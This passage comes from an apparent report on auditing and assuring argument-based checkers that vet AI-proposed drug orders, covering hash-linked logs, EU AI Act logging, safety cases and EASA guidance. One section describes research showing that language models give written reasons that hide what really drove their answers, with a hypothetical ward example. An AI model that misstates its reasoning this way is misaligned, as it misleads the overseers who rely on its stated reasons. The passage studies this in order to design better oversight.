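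This is most serious when the model writes and scores new arguments for each patient, because the most important judgements are then opaque and nobody has approved them. If experts have approved the arguments and preferences beforehand and the model only extracts facts, a pharmacist can compare those facts with the patient's file before the order goes through.

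## What the audit record must contain and whether reviewers can use it

A pharmacist checks an order against the patient's file as it stands that day. An investigator may review that check a year later, when the file has changed, the hospital has revised its guideline and the company has replaced the model. The investigator then has only what the hospital stored at the time of the check.

### A record of a stopped prescription

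The TMP/Sulfa order is for a patient who takes warfarin and, according to a scanned letter, once reacted badly to TMP/Sulfa. This time the model reads the letter and the checker stops the order. To repeat the check, a third party needs at least the items in this invented record.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | No. 48213, 14 March 2026, 09:42:07 |
| Identity | Dr Shah placed the order; the checker acted under its own account |
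| Proposed action | TMP/Sulfa, one tablet a day, to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia |
| Facts and sources | Takes warfarin (drug list, 08:55 that day); weak immunity (clinic note, 2 March); can attend blood tests (nurse's note, 13 March); severe reaction to co-trimoxazole (scanned letter, 2019, page 2) |
| Versions | Hospital guideline 7.2; checker 3.1; name and version of the model that extracted the facts |
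| Rules applied | Guideline rules 12 (warfarin), 13 (monitoring) and 31 (past reactions) |
| Arguments accepted | Reaction, Monitoring |
| Arguments rejected | Treat, defeated by Reaction; Bleeding, defeated by Monitoring |
| Preference used | Monitoring above Bleeding, from rule 13 |
| Verdict | Stopped, with the exact message on the doctor's screen |
| Override | None so far |

Suppose a consultant overrides the block that afternoon because the patient took the drug safely in 2022. The hospital should add a second entry with her name, the time, her reason and the document she relied on, and leave the first entry unchanged. A later entry should record the outcome, including whether the pharmacy dispensed the drug and whether the patient came to harm.

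The audit record should include the source and time of each fact, which matter as much as the fact itself. If a drug list showing warfarin was last updated in January, an investigator reviewing a decision made in March would want to know whether the patient was still taking it. The record should also show whether a search found no allergy or no search was run, because either could leave the allergy field blank.

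Hospitals also need such records for orders that pass. In the invented hospital with 10,000 orders, five harmful orders set off no alert. If the hospital kept records only of alerts, nobody could find out what data the checker had on those five patients.

### Logging, explanation and replay

A log lists events in order, with entries such as "09:42:07, order stopped". An explanation gives a reader reasons, for example that the patient reacted badly to the drug in 2019. In a replay, someone runs the same version of the checker on the stored facts and rules and compares the new verdict with the old one.

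A system can have any of these without the others. A log of times and verdicts contains no reasons. An explanation may be persuasive and still leave out the rule that decided the case. A replay of ACAS X would reproduce an advisory without making the reason for it clear.

Replay is the strictest of the three because it can fail. If rerunning the stored rules on the stored facts produces a different verdict, the record is incomplete, someone has changed it, or the software did not work as its developers believed. If the verdict is the same, the investigator knows that it follows from the stored material, though some of that material may be false.

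An investigator can also change one thing and run the check again. Without the Reaction argument, the order for TMP/Sulfa passes, because Monitoring defeats Bleeding. Without the Bleeding argument, the check still stops the order. The result therefore depended on the scanned letter rather than the warfarin, so the investigator should focus on the letter.

The language model is harder to replay, because its answers can vary and a company may withdraw a version. The hospital should therefore store the model's input text and the facts it extracted, and start the replay from those facts. The replay then reproduces everything the checker did with the facts, but an investigator who doubts the extraction has to check the facts against the original documents.

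### How a hash-linked log reveals changes

An append-only log lets software add entries but not edit or delete them. This prevents accidental changes, but an administrator with access to the underlying files may still be able to alter the entries. Linking the entries with hashes makes such changes detectable.

A hash function turns any text into a short string, and a small change in the text gives a completely different string. In a hash-linked log, the software calculates the hash of each entry eₙ from the entry itself and the previous hash:

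hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

A toy hash chain multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the dose in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The starting hash is 0, and somebody later changes the first dose in the log from 160 mg to 80 mg.

| Dose in the entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 160 mg (changed to 80 mg) | 160 | 80 |
| 5 mg | 125 | 565 |
| 40 mg | 915 | 995 |

An auditor who wrote down 915 last week will see that something earlier in the log has changed. A forger could easily cheat the toy function by adjusting another dose until the last hash was 915 again. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a real hash function.

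The auditor needs that copy of the old hash because an administrator who controls the whole log can change the first dose and recalculate every later hash, leaving the log consistent. The hospital should therefore send its latest hash to an outside party, such as a regulator. If it does so every midnight, an administrator who hears about a bleed at noon can still rewrite that morning's entries undetected.

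Hashes protect false entries as well as true ones. If Dr Shah's colleague placed the order under her login, the log will preserve the wrong name. It will also preserve the wrong allergy if the scanned letter belonged to another patient. Hashes also cannot reveal a check that was never logged. To find missing entries, an auditor needs a second source, such as the pharmacy's list of dispensed drugs.

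### What Agentic Redux proves

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) presents mathematical proofs about an audit log. Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, is for groups of language-model agents that work on the same case. He built it for the billing rules of an Arizona public health programme that pays for a limited number of drug tests per patient.

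In one example, David has gone more than 90 days since his last positive test, so the programme will pay for three detailed tests in 90 days. One on 23 March is negative. On 26 March a simpler test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test to confirm the result. The programme will not pay for it, because the positive result has moved David into a group that gets only one detailed test every seven days. A billing agent without the new result would wrongly tell him that he is covered.

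In Agentic Redux, each agent has access to only part of the case and can only propose actions. A central program, which Sterling calls the meta-agent, has access to the whole case. It computes how the proposed action would change the case and tests the result against a list of rules, one at a time. If the result passes every rule, the program carries out the action. At the first failure, it stops and either rejects the proposal or refers it to a person, depending on the rule.

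Sterling proves two main theorems about a mathematical model of this design. The first is that if the case obeys all the rules at the start, it obeys them from then on, whatever the agents propose, even if an agent is hallucinating or somebody has deliberately misled it. The second is that every decision by the meta-agent adds exactly one entry to the log, nothing else adds an entry, and no entry ever changes. The log stores each refusal with the rule that failed.

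These are useful guarantees, and they do not depend on the language models behaving well. They do depend on several assumptions:

- **The rules express the real policy.** If somebody types 70 days instead of seven, the meta-agent will enforce 70.
- **The facts are true.** Sterling leaves it to the surrounding software to record outside events faithfully.
- **The running program matches the model.** He warns that real software has bugs and recommends a separate layer to watch for violations.
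- **Nobody edits the stored log by other means.** The theorem covers what the program does, not what an administrator does to its files, so the hospital would still need something like hashes.

The theorems also don't show that the system ever does anything useful. A meta-agent that refused every proposal would satisfy both. Sterling leaves to a later paper the question of whether good outcomes eventually happen.

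Human overrides weaken the first theorem, because the extended design lets an authorised person resolve a case in a way that breaks the rules. The guarantee then holds only if every human decision follows them. The log still stores the result of every rule for each change a person makes, so an auditor can quickly find the overrides that broke one. The proof also assumes that the agents do nothing while they wait for the person. That is reasonable for one patient's billing, but a hospital could not suspend all its prescribing over one disputed order.

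The log contains less than an investigator would want. Sterling says that entries for approved actions include the new state of the case, but his formal definition has only an identifier, the time, the action and the word "approved". An investigator could rebuild the state by replaying every approved action from the start, if someone had kept the starting state and the right version of the code. For a refusal, the log records only the first rule that failed. If the warfarin rule came before the allergy rule, the entry for the TMP/Sulfa order might list only the warfarin problem, and a doctor who fixed it would then run into the allergy rule.

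Sterling says a language model wrote about 90% of the text in the proof appendix. He says he caught errors in earlier versions and that the current ones look good to him. The argument for the first theorem is simple enough to be plausible, since only the meta-agent can change anything and it checks the rules first. But the paper's title claims a proof, so the proofs deserve an independent check, preferably by a program built to verify them.

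### Logging duties under the AI Act

No general law requires a record as full as the one for the TMP/Sulfa order. Article 12 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty. It will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

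The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The European Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether the standards were ready, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards exist.

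Article 12 describes what the logs are for but leaves their contents mostly open. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, let the maker monitor it after sale, and let the user monitor it in operation. The article lists specific items only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. These items include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. The maker of a prescription checker has to work out its own list and could arguably comply without storing any rejected arguments.

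The EU AI Act requires makers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Organisations that use the systems have a similar six-month minimum, according to *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) by FireTail, which sells AI security software. Six months is too short if a patient complains about a bleed a year later, so a hospital would do better to keep the logs for as long as patients can bring claims.

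The duty also won't cover many checkers. The Act exempts fixed rules, so it may not cover a solver with hand-written arguments, though it may cover the language model that supplies the solver's facts. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that most of the Act also doesn't apply directly to products under a separate list of laws that covers aviation. For medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing law already gives equal protection, and it may then relax requirements, including logging.

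In a process plant, much depends on whether the AI is a "safety component". The amended definition covers a component if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A program that blocks dangerous valve commands would qualify, but one that only saves energy would not, unless a fault in it could hurt someone.

### The standard for AI logs

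ISO and IEC are writing a standard for these logs, ISO/IEC 24970. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says the standard sets out common requirements and structure for recording events, for use alongside a risk management system. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final draft stage by 5 June 2026 but was not finished. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the European edition, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), gives an expected publication date of 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first logging duties begin.

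A companion European standard, EN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft separates changes inside the system, such as sensor values and performance, from changes outside it, such as a new group of users. Under the draft, makers would use risk management to decide which events to log. This is sensible for a prescription checker, whose maker could list the ways a patient might be harmed and work out what an investigator would need in each case.

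### Other record-keeping rules

The American rules on electronic records are older and more specific about tampering. eCFR's *Part 11* (1997) applies to electronic records that FDA regulations require, such as a device maker's quality records, but generally not to a hospital's ordinary prescriptions. A system must automatically record the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change must not hide what was there before. The company must keep this audit trail for at least as long as the record and be able to give inspectors a readable copy.

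Part 11 also requires each electronic signature to include the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. Recording the meaning would have helped with the override reasons in Boston, where a click could mean that a prescriber had considered the alert or just wanted to get past it. But the rule only covers who did what to a record, so a company could comply by keeping a complete history of changes to a verdict that nobody can explain.

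The FDA acknowledges companies' concerns that some readings of the rules, especially on validation, audit trails and retention, would raise costs and discourage new technology without much benefit to public health. Makers of an argument-based checker are likely to raise the same objection, because it would produce far more to store than a system that records only signatures.

Aviation and process plants have their own records, which preserve different parts of a decision.

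| Record | What it preserves well | What an investigator may lack |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act logs | Events during the system's operation | Rejected arguments; anything deleted after six months |
| Part 11 audit trail | Who changed a record, and when | The reason for a verdict |
| Flight recorders | The aircraft's movements and the sounds in the cockpit | Reasons that nobody spoke aloud |
| Plant safety records | Tests, shutdowns and bypasses | What the operator believed at the time |

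Flight recorders collect data continuously, so an investigator can compare what TCAS advised with what the pilot did even if nobody flagged the event at the time. But the recorders overwrite their oldest data, so an airline has to secure them soon after an incident.

Plant records depend more on people. A shutdown system may store each demand automatically, but a technician has to write down the result of each test. Controls on bypasses work only if somebody records when each bypass began and ended.

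### Whether reviewers find the errors

A complete record is of little use if nobody has time to read it. The hypothetical hospital produces 995 alerts for every 10,000 orders. If a pharmacist needs five minutes for each record, reviewing all the alerts takes about 83 hours. Random sampling would rarely find the harmful orders that produced no alert. Only five of the 9,005 orders without an alert are harmful, so a sample of 50 has less than a 3% chance of including any.

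Reviewers should therefore choose records for a reason. They could start with patients who later bled or had an allergic reaction and work back to the checks on their drugs. They could also replay a month of past orders through a new version of the checker and read only the orders whose verdict changes.

Even someone who reads the reasons may not notice that they are wrong. FDA's review criterion is meant to keep clinicians from relying blindly on a recommendation by letting them see its basis, but the evidence that this works is weak. In the CAPSULE experiment, many doctors never opened the reasons. The experiment also couldn't test whether reasons help doctors notice bad advice, because the program's advice was always right by the researchers' standard.

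Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in the medical journal JAMA. They gave clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge the likely causes. Some cases came with predictions from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to treat old age as a sign of pneumonia. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

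The biased predictions made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and the explanations did not significantly reduce this effect. The clinicians could have seen that a biased model was relying on irrelevant parts of the image, but most apparently did not draw the right conclusion.

This is discouraging for the use of explanations as a safety measure. However, a coloured patch on an X-ray is a vague reason. The experiment did not include written arguments such as "This patient is over 80, so she probably has pneumonia", which a doctor could dispute much more easily. The clinicians also worked online from descriptions of real patients and could not examine them.

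An auditor has more time than these clinicians, can see the full file and often knows that something went wrong. Knowing the outcome can help, but it can also mislead, because a reasonable decision may look careless after the patient has bled. A hospital could test its auditors by planting faults in some old records, such as an outdated rule or a fact with the wrong source, and counting how many they find. The test should also include sound decisions that ended badly, to see whether the auditors wrongly blame the checker.

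### Stated reasons and actual causes

A language model can write a reason for every step it takes, but an audit record made of these reasons may not show what caused the model's answer, because the reasons are also output of the model. Reasons written after the answer cannot have caused it, and even reasons written first are only one possible influence on it, along with everything else in the model's input, including things that the reasons never mention.

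Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. In their written reasoning, the models justified A on other grounds and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

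The same could happen on a ward. If every example in a model's instructions ends with an approved order, the model may approve the TMP/Sulfa because of this pattern but write that frequent blood tests will make the combination safe. An investigator who checked this stated reason against the guideline would find nothing wrong with it. The actual cause would be in the instructions, so the hospital has to store them in full.

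A separate checker avoids this problem for its own verdict. The solver receives only four arguments, the attacks between them and a preference, without the model's instructions or the examples in them, and it calculates the result by a published procedure. If the record gives Reaction as the reason for stopping the order, an investigator can remove Reaction, run the solver again and confirm that the order passes. This test does not work on a model's explanation. Deleting a sentence from the explanation does not show what caused the original answer, and running the model again with altered text produces a new answer with its own causes.

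This holds only if the solver makes the final decision, which it did not in Han and colleagues' fact-checking experiments. A hospital has to connect the solver's verdict directly to the order so that no model can reinterpret the verdict.

The solver's record also leaves out the model's earlier work, so it doesn't show why the model read the 2019 letter as describing a severe reaction rather than a mild one. The hospital should still keep the model's written reasoning about the letter, labelled as the model's output, because it may contain a clue to why, such as a symptom that appears nowhere in the letter. But the pharmacist who wants to know whether the reaction was severe should read the letter.

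## Fitting an argument-based checker into a safety case

An audit record can show why a checker stopped one order for TMP/Sulfa, but before a hospital switches the checker on, somebody has to argue that it will be safe enough for all future orders. In England, DCB0129 already requires the makers of health software to write a clinical safety case report. A checker that weighs reasons for and against each order still needs a safety case, although parts of it are easier to write.

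### Claims, evidence and doubts

*Argument Representation for Dependable Computer-Based Systems* (Gurr, 2002) distinguishes decision arguments from the arguments in a safety case. A safety case usually rests on a mix of test reports, analyses and procedures, so engineers often draw its argument as a diagram.

The best-known way to do this is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A box at the top of the diagram contains the main claim. Boxes below it break the claim into smaller ones, until each rests on a piece of evidence, drawn as a circle. Gurr's example comes from a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe. One part of the safety case claimed that the switchover to the new rules would not endanger traffic. Below it were the claims that the hazards of the switchover had been identified and that measures against them were in place. A reviewer who doubts the second claim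 can go straight to the documents beneath it.

A diagram usually needs a few more elements. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), about a computer model of British airspace, lists context, strategies, assumptions and justifications. For a drug checker, the context might be the adult wards of one hospital. A strategy groups the claims, for example by part of the software. An assumption is something the argument relies on, such as the hospital keeping its guideline up to date. A justification explains the team's reasoning.

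Gurr complained that most such notations gave little help in judging whether an argument was good. A diagram with evidence under every branch looks finished even if half of that evidence is irrelevant.

Assurance 2.0, a newer method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, includes the doubts in the diagram as well, calling them defeaters. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem with an example. A student called Tim offers to drive a teenage boy to a football game, and a safety case has to convince the boy's father that Tim is a safe driver.

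Suppose that people who praise Tim's driving also mention a minor accident missing from the official record. Their report is a rebutting defeater because it contradicts the claim that he has had no accidents. If his licence comes from another state, he may still be a safe driver, but the licence is weaker evidence that he drives safely on the roads he will use. This is an undercutting defeater because it weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. The father should also notice that nobody has mentioned the condition of the car.

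Developers of a safety case must answer each defeater, change the claim, or leave the defeater in the diagram as a remaining doubt. This resembles Dung's argumentation frameworks, since defeaters attack claims and answers attack defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby assess the positive case, the negative case and the remaining doubts separately instead of reducing the result to a single score.

### A safety case for a checker of drug orders

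Suppose a hospital wants to claim that its checker is safe enough to pass or stop orders for 30 listed drugs on its adult wards. It could divide that claim into five smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules are right | Two pharmacists compared every rule with the guideline; tests on safe and dangerous orders | The guideline is current | The guideline ignores patients with two of the diseases it covers |
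| The solver implements the rules | Tests against a second solver | The hospital runs the version that passed | The tests contained no arguments that attack each other in a circle |
| The inputs are sound | A comparison of extracted facts with 500 patient files | Other hospitals' letters reach the file | The language model skips scanned letters |
| The verdict arrives in time | Response times over a month | The network is working | The month did not include a winter peak |
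| Overrides are controlled | Stored reasons; a monthly review against the charts | Doctors use their own logins | Doctors paste the same reason into every override |

To answer the defeater about scanned letters, the team could test the model on old files in which a letter records a severe reaction and count how many of these letters it finds. If the model misses some, the team could require someone to confirm that the patient tolerates the drug. Or the team could narrow the main claim to patients whose files contain no scanned documents, which would be honest but might exclude most patients on the ward.

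The table as a whole also has a defeater. All five claims could be true while a patient waits three days for a drug that the checker correctly left undecided, much as patients waited in the Pennsylvania trial. The five claims are therefore not enough to establish the main one. The hospital needs a sixth claim about who deals with stopped and undecided orders and how quickly.

### Traceability and determinism

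Arguments help most with traceability. An argument-based checker allows links like those DO-178C requires for aircraft software. In medicine, for example, a reviewer can trace a sentence in a guideline to a rule, the rule to the arguments it produces, and those arguments to the verdict on a patient.

The solver is also unusually easy to test, because the grounded extension has a short, exact definition. Four arguments allow 16 possible attacks, counting self-attacks, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible frameworks. A second program could find the right answer for each by trying every set of arguments and picking the smallest that fits the definition. The order for TMP/Sulfa involved four arguments, so this test would cover every pattern of attacks that such an order could produce. Five arguments give about 34 million frameworks, which is still manageable, but larger frameworks need a proof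 or tests on a sample.

Few safety-critical programs can be tested this thoroughly. But the test covers only the solver, which was never the part most likely to fail.

The solver is also easy to make deterministic, so a test it passes today will also pass tomorrow. If a language model extracts the facts, the same file can produce different verdicts on different runs. The team would then have to run each test file several times and count any file with differing verdicts as a failure, even if most of the runs were right.

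A deterministic checker can still give opposite verdicts on patients who are nearly identical. If monitoring is acceptable only for patients who can attend weekly blood tests, someone who can attend every eight days may get the opposite verdict from someone who can attend every seven. Tests should include pairs of patients who differ only slightly, so that a clinician can judge whether each difference in verdict makes sense.

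### Independence

Suppose a language model proposes drug orders, and one in 200 is harmful. If the checker misses a tenth of the harmful orders, one order in 2,000 is harmful and gets through. Now suppose the checker uses the same model to read patients' files, and a fifth of the harmful orders come from letters that the model misreads. The checker will miss all of these and a tenth of the rest, or 28% in total. About one order in 700 is then harmful and gets through, nearly three times as many.

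Exchanging arguments can make a checker less independent of the proposer. A safety bag receives only a command, but an argument-based checker may also receive the proposer's account of the patient. That account may be incomplete, so the checker, like the Guardian Agent, needs its own access to the patient's data. The safety case should list every source, model and guideline that the proposer and checker share.

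### Response time

The solver takes a tiny fraction of a second for a handful of arguments, so response time depends mostly on the rest of the system. In Bąba and Chudziak's tests, a language model typically took 2.8 seconds to check one map of arguments. Ten such steps would take 28 seconds. That delay would be acceptable for a doctor ordering next week's tablets, but not for an operator with 40 seconds before a shutdown. It would also be too long for TCAS, which repeats its whole calculation every second.

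The safety case also has to state the longest acceptable wait for a verdict, rather than a typical time, and what happens when the checker exceeds it. A railway can keep the signal red until the verdict arrives. A hospital that treated every late verdict as a refusal would delay urgent drugs whenever the network was slow, while treating late verdicts as approvals would leave it without a check at the busiest times. Sending late cases to a pharmacist is better, provided that the hospital has enough pharmacists to handle them when many verdicts are late.

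### Completeness of the rules

Arguments help only a little with dangers missing from the rules. Critical questions and compulsory arguments reveal some of these dangers, but neither can show that the rules are complete.

The hospital could at least get a rough measure of the checker's gaps from past harm. It could take the last 100 serious drug injuries on its wards and ask whether any rule in the checker could have produced an argument against the order behind each one. If 12 had no such rule, the team would have 12 specific gaps to fill and good reason to expect more. This would work better than asking the rule-writers what they had left out, but it would still miss injuries that nobody recognised as drug injuries.

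### Three thousand cases without an error

Arguments yield no failure rate. A hospital can get one only by counting, and the numbers are discouraging.

Suppose the hospital wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 verdict in 1,000 is wrong. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n correct verdicts in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. The hospital needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

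n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Showing with 95% confidence that a checker's error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 test cases without an error. If the checker makes one error, the same claim takes about 4,700 cases, and with two errors it takes about 6,300. A team that repairs the checker after an error should restart the count, because the earlier results came from a different checker.

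Someone also has to determine the right verdict for each case, preferably without seeing the checker's verdict. At five minutes each, 3,000 cases take 250 hours.

The cases must be representative of the orders the checker will handle and independent of each other. Repeated alerts about the same patient, which were common in the Pennsylvania trial, contain much less information than alerts about different patients. The hospital must also decide how to count undecided cases, because a checker that left every order undecided would never give a wrong verdict.

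Even a perfect score on 3,000 representative orders would be weak evidence that the checker catches harmful ones. In the invented hospital, one order in 200 is harmful, so the sample would contain about 15 harmful orders. If the checker caught all 15, its true miss rate could still be 18%, because a checker with that miss rate has a 5% chance of catching 15 in a row. The miss rate corresponds to how often a shutdown function fails on demand in process control. On this evidence, the checker would not qualify even for SIL 1, which allows a failure rate of at most 10%.

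The checker would have to catch about 300 harmful orders in a row to show that it misses fewer than 1% of them. The hospital would have to go through 60,000 ordinary orders to find that many. It could collect known harmful orders from its records instead, but somebody noticed those, and the checker may do worse on the ones that nobody noticed.

Once the errors have been counted, the stored arguments show whether each one came from a missing fact, a bad rule or the wrong preference, and so what to repair. If each verdict depends on four extracted facts and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, about 4% of orders will involve at least one wrong fact, assuming the errors are independent. Not every wrong fact will change the verdict, but 4% is far more than 1 in 1,000, so the team should probably spend most of its effort on the inputs.

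### A case base that keeps learning

The count also assumes that the checker stays the same, and ProCLAIM's case base is meant to change. Suppose the checker prefers the argument that a smoker without COPD has usable lungs as long as at least 80% of such transplants have succeeded (an invented threshold). The case base contains 15 such transplants, of which 12 succeeded, which is exactly 80%. If another one fails, the rate drops to 75%, the preference disappears, and the next such lung is undecided instead of accepted. The checker in use then differs from the one the reviewers approved, even though nobody has edited a rule or installed an update.

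Hospitals could avoid this by freezing the case base and releasing new versions at fixed times, say every three months. Before each release, the team would rerun old cases and have clinicians examine every verdict that changed. This is close to the change control plans that the FDA accepts for retrained devices. However, a correction identified in January may not take effect until April, so the procedure needs a faster route for urgent ones.

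For transplants, any change the case base makes to the checker should require approval, whether it makes the checker stricter or more lenient. A stricter checker discards more lungs, and patients die waiting for them.

### What EASA asks of symbolic AI

In aviation, such a checker would be covered by the draft guidance on symbolic AI that EASA released in June 2026 as Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper on AI, which was open for comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The paper is not binding, and EASA's first formal rule proposal does not yet cover such a checker. That proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and EASA will extend the framework to knowledge-based technologies later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

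A presentation on ICAO's website defines the category broadly, as solving problems by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base, and includes inference engines and expert systems. An argumentation solver that works from a coded flight manual would almost certainly count.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of the 239-page paper, explains how EASA distinguishes symbolic AI from traditional programs. People write every rule of a traditional program into the code and can trace it, but EASA wants additional assurance for symbolic AI because a reasoning engine draws its own inferences from the knowledge base. This distinction may be hard to apply to a checker with 40 rules and a solver that a person could follow on paper. Elektra's safety bag, whose rules were written in an AI language, might well count as AI if it were on an aircraft,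 although it was simpler than many ordinary programs.

According to the essay, EASA wants the assurance to concentrate on the knowledge more than on the code. Suppose an airline wants a checker for a crew's choice of airport in an emergency. Its developer would have to show that the knowledge base is:

- correct, so that the runway length it requires matches the aircraft's manual
- complete, so that it doesn't overlook airports that close at night
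- representative of the conditions in which the airline flies

The developer would also have to declare those conditions, such as the aircraft types and regions, and stay within them. EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a system that learns or reasons, so it aims to limit and manage the uncertainty. This helps an argument-based checker, because a team might be able to support the claim "complete for these 60 airports and this aircraft", but not a claim of completeness without stated limits.

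Every application would go through safety, security and ethics assessments, but the depth of the other work would depend on how much harm a failure could do and how much authority the AI has. EASA also distinguishes the explanation a pilot needs at the time from the technical account that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need. A checker that stores the whole framework and displays only the decisive argument would fit this distinction well.

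According to the essay, EASA's paper also allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs in order to gather real-world data. A hospital could similarly collect its 3,000 cases by running the checker silently while pharmacists make the decisions. The essay says the paper also describes an independent oversight system that would take the place of a person keeping watch in operations with little or no human involvement. An argument-based checker might be a candidate for this role, but nobody would be there to settle its undecided cases, so it would need a safe default for each.

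### When a tool's output is fully verified

Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it is reliable enough for its task. In its September 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA says that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". An organisation that relies on a tool's output for a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

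EASA is writing about AI-based tools that approved organisations use, such as a program that helps a manufacturer prepare documents. It doesn't promise that these tools will avoid qualification, since a risk-based filter for each area of aviation would decide which ones need it. But the principle is sensible, and it offers developers an attractive way to use a language model that nobody can certify. They could let the model draft and then verify everything it produces, though they would have to work out what full verification involves.

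| Output of the language model | Full verification | Is it practical? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 rules drafted from a guideline | People compare every rule with the text, then read the guideline again for rules that are missing | Yes, after each revision |
| Conflicts among the 40 rules | Somebody examines all 780 pairs | Yes, about 13 hours at a minute a pair |
| Facts about each patient | Somebody reads the patient's whole file before every order | Hardly ever |

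Checking the model's list isn't enough, because the list may be missing rules. A reviewer who reads only the 40 drafts could approve all of them and never notice that the model left out a forty-first recommendation. Checking larger rule sets by hand also quickly becomes impractical. Comparing every pair of Xie and Du's 565 rules would take more than 2,600 hours at a minute a pair. A team would need a program to find the conflicts, and would have to qualify that program because it would be relying on it.

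The last row is the most awkward. A pharmacist could take a few minutes to confirm the four facts the model extracted for the TMP/Sulfa order, but would not find the 2019 letter if the model had missed it. Fully verifying the extraction means repeating it, which leaves little reason to use the model. A model that reads files while the checker is running should therefore not get the exemption.

"Independently" adds a further condition, which probably rules out a second language model with similar training. Developers who check their own rules may also lack independence, because they may read what they meant instead of what they wrote. If independent reviewers look at every rule but catch only nine errors in ten, some errors remain. A regulator would therefore have to say whether verifying all the output means reviewing every rule or finding every error.

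For the same reason, developers can't reverse the argument and claim that the language model proposing the orders needs no qualification because the checker verifies it. The checker tests an order only against its own rules, which don't cover every way the order could cause harm. At most, using the checker justifies less scrutiny of the model and more of the checker.

ISO is also working on the same question. Its draft standard on AI and functional safety has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from a workshop on software for safety-critical systems.

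### Software that examines a safety case

A safety case for a checker with hundreds of rules would itself be hard to review. To help with this, Murugesan and colleagues use s(CASP), an automated reasoning program that works out whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules and exceptions, and shows the reasoning behind its answer.

Whoever writes a safety case labels each statement with an object, a property and an environment. For "The ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", the labels are the software, fitness for purpose and the intended environment. ArduCopter is an open-source drone system that the researchers used as a test case. An add-on then translates the whole diagram into logic, with evidence as facts, arguments as rules and the main claim as a query. If s(CASP) can derive the main claim, it displays the steps. If it can't, the user has it derive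 the opposite, and it lists the unresolved defeaters.

The researchers also wrote rules for common faults, which s(CASP) looks for in the diagram:

- Two statements contradict each other, for example that a system has no vulnerabilities and that it has residual security risks.
- A claim lacks some of the evidence it needs. A claim about testing might require that the tests cover every requirement, that they passed, and that they exercised enough of the code.
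- Something is true of most items of a kind but not all. In the ArduCopter example, the security assessment was not marked as complete.
- Two parts of the argument assume different standards, such as testing for level C software and code coverage for level A.

For the drug checker, the hospital could add a rule that every source of facts must have an accuracy test. The program would then detect that the drug list had one and the scanned letters did not. Automating this check makes sense because it is tedious, people do it badly, and it has to be repeated whenever the safety case changes.

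s(CASP) reasons about the labels, not the contents of the documents. If the accuracy test used only typed letters and somebody labelled it "accuracy test complete", the program would accept it. If nobody had listed scanned letters as a source, the program would not flag their absence. ProCLAIM has the same limitation.

Murugesan and colleagues also tried using language models to fill in the labels, and describe the current support as limited. They report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. They don't report how many real faults the program found that experienced reviewers had missed, which would be much better evidence. Their team includes Bloomfield and Rushby, who devised Assurance 2.0.

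### Compliance by construction

Language models can also write the arguments. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a design in which a model drafts an argument and an ordinary program determines whether it may enter the official record. The design borrows its format from safety cases but applies it to individual decisions, such as whether somebody is eligible for a public benefit.

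The model must produce a graph with labelled parts, including claims, rules, evidence and assumptions. The program accepts it only if it passes five checks:

1. Every claim has at least one piece of evidence, or a label that marks it as an assumption for a person to approve.
2. All the evidence comes from authorised sources.
3. The graph includes every step that the policy requires.
4. No claims directly contradict each other unless the graph shows the conflict openly.
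5. Every part that the model wrote has a record of the model's version, the instructions, the documents it retrieved and any human edits.

If a draft fails, the program explains why, and the model or a person tries again.

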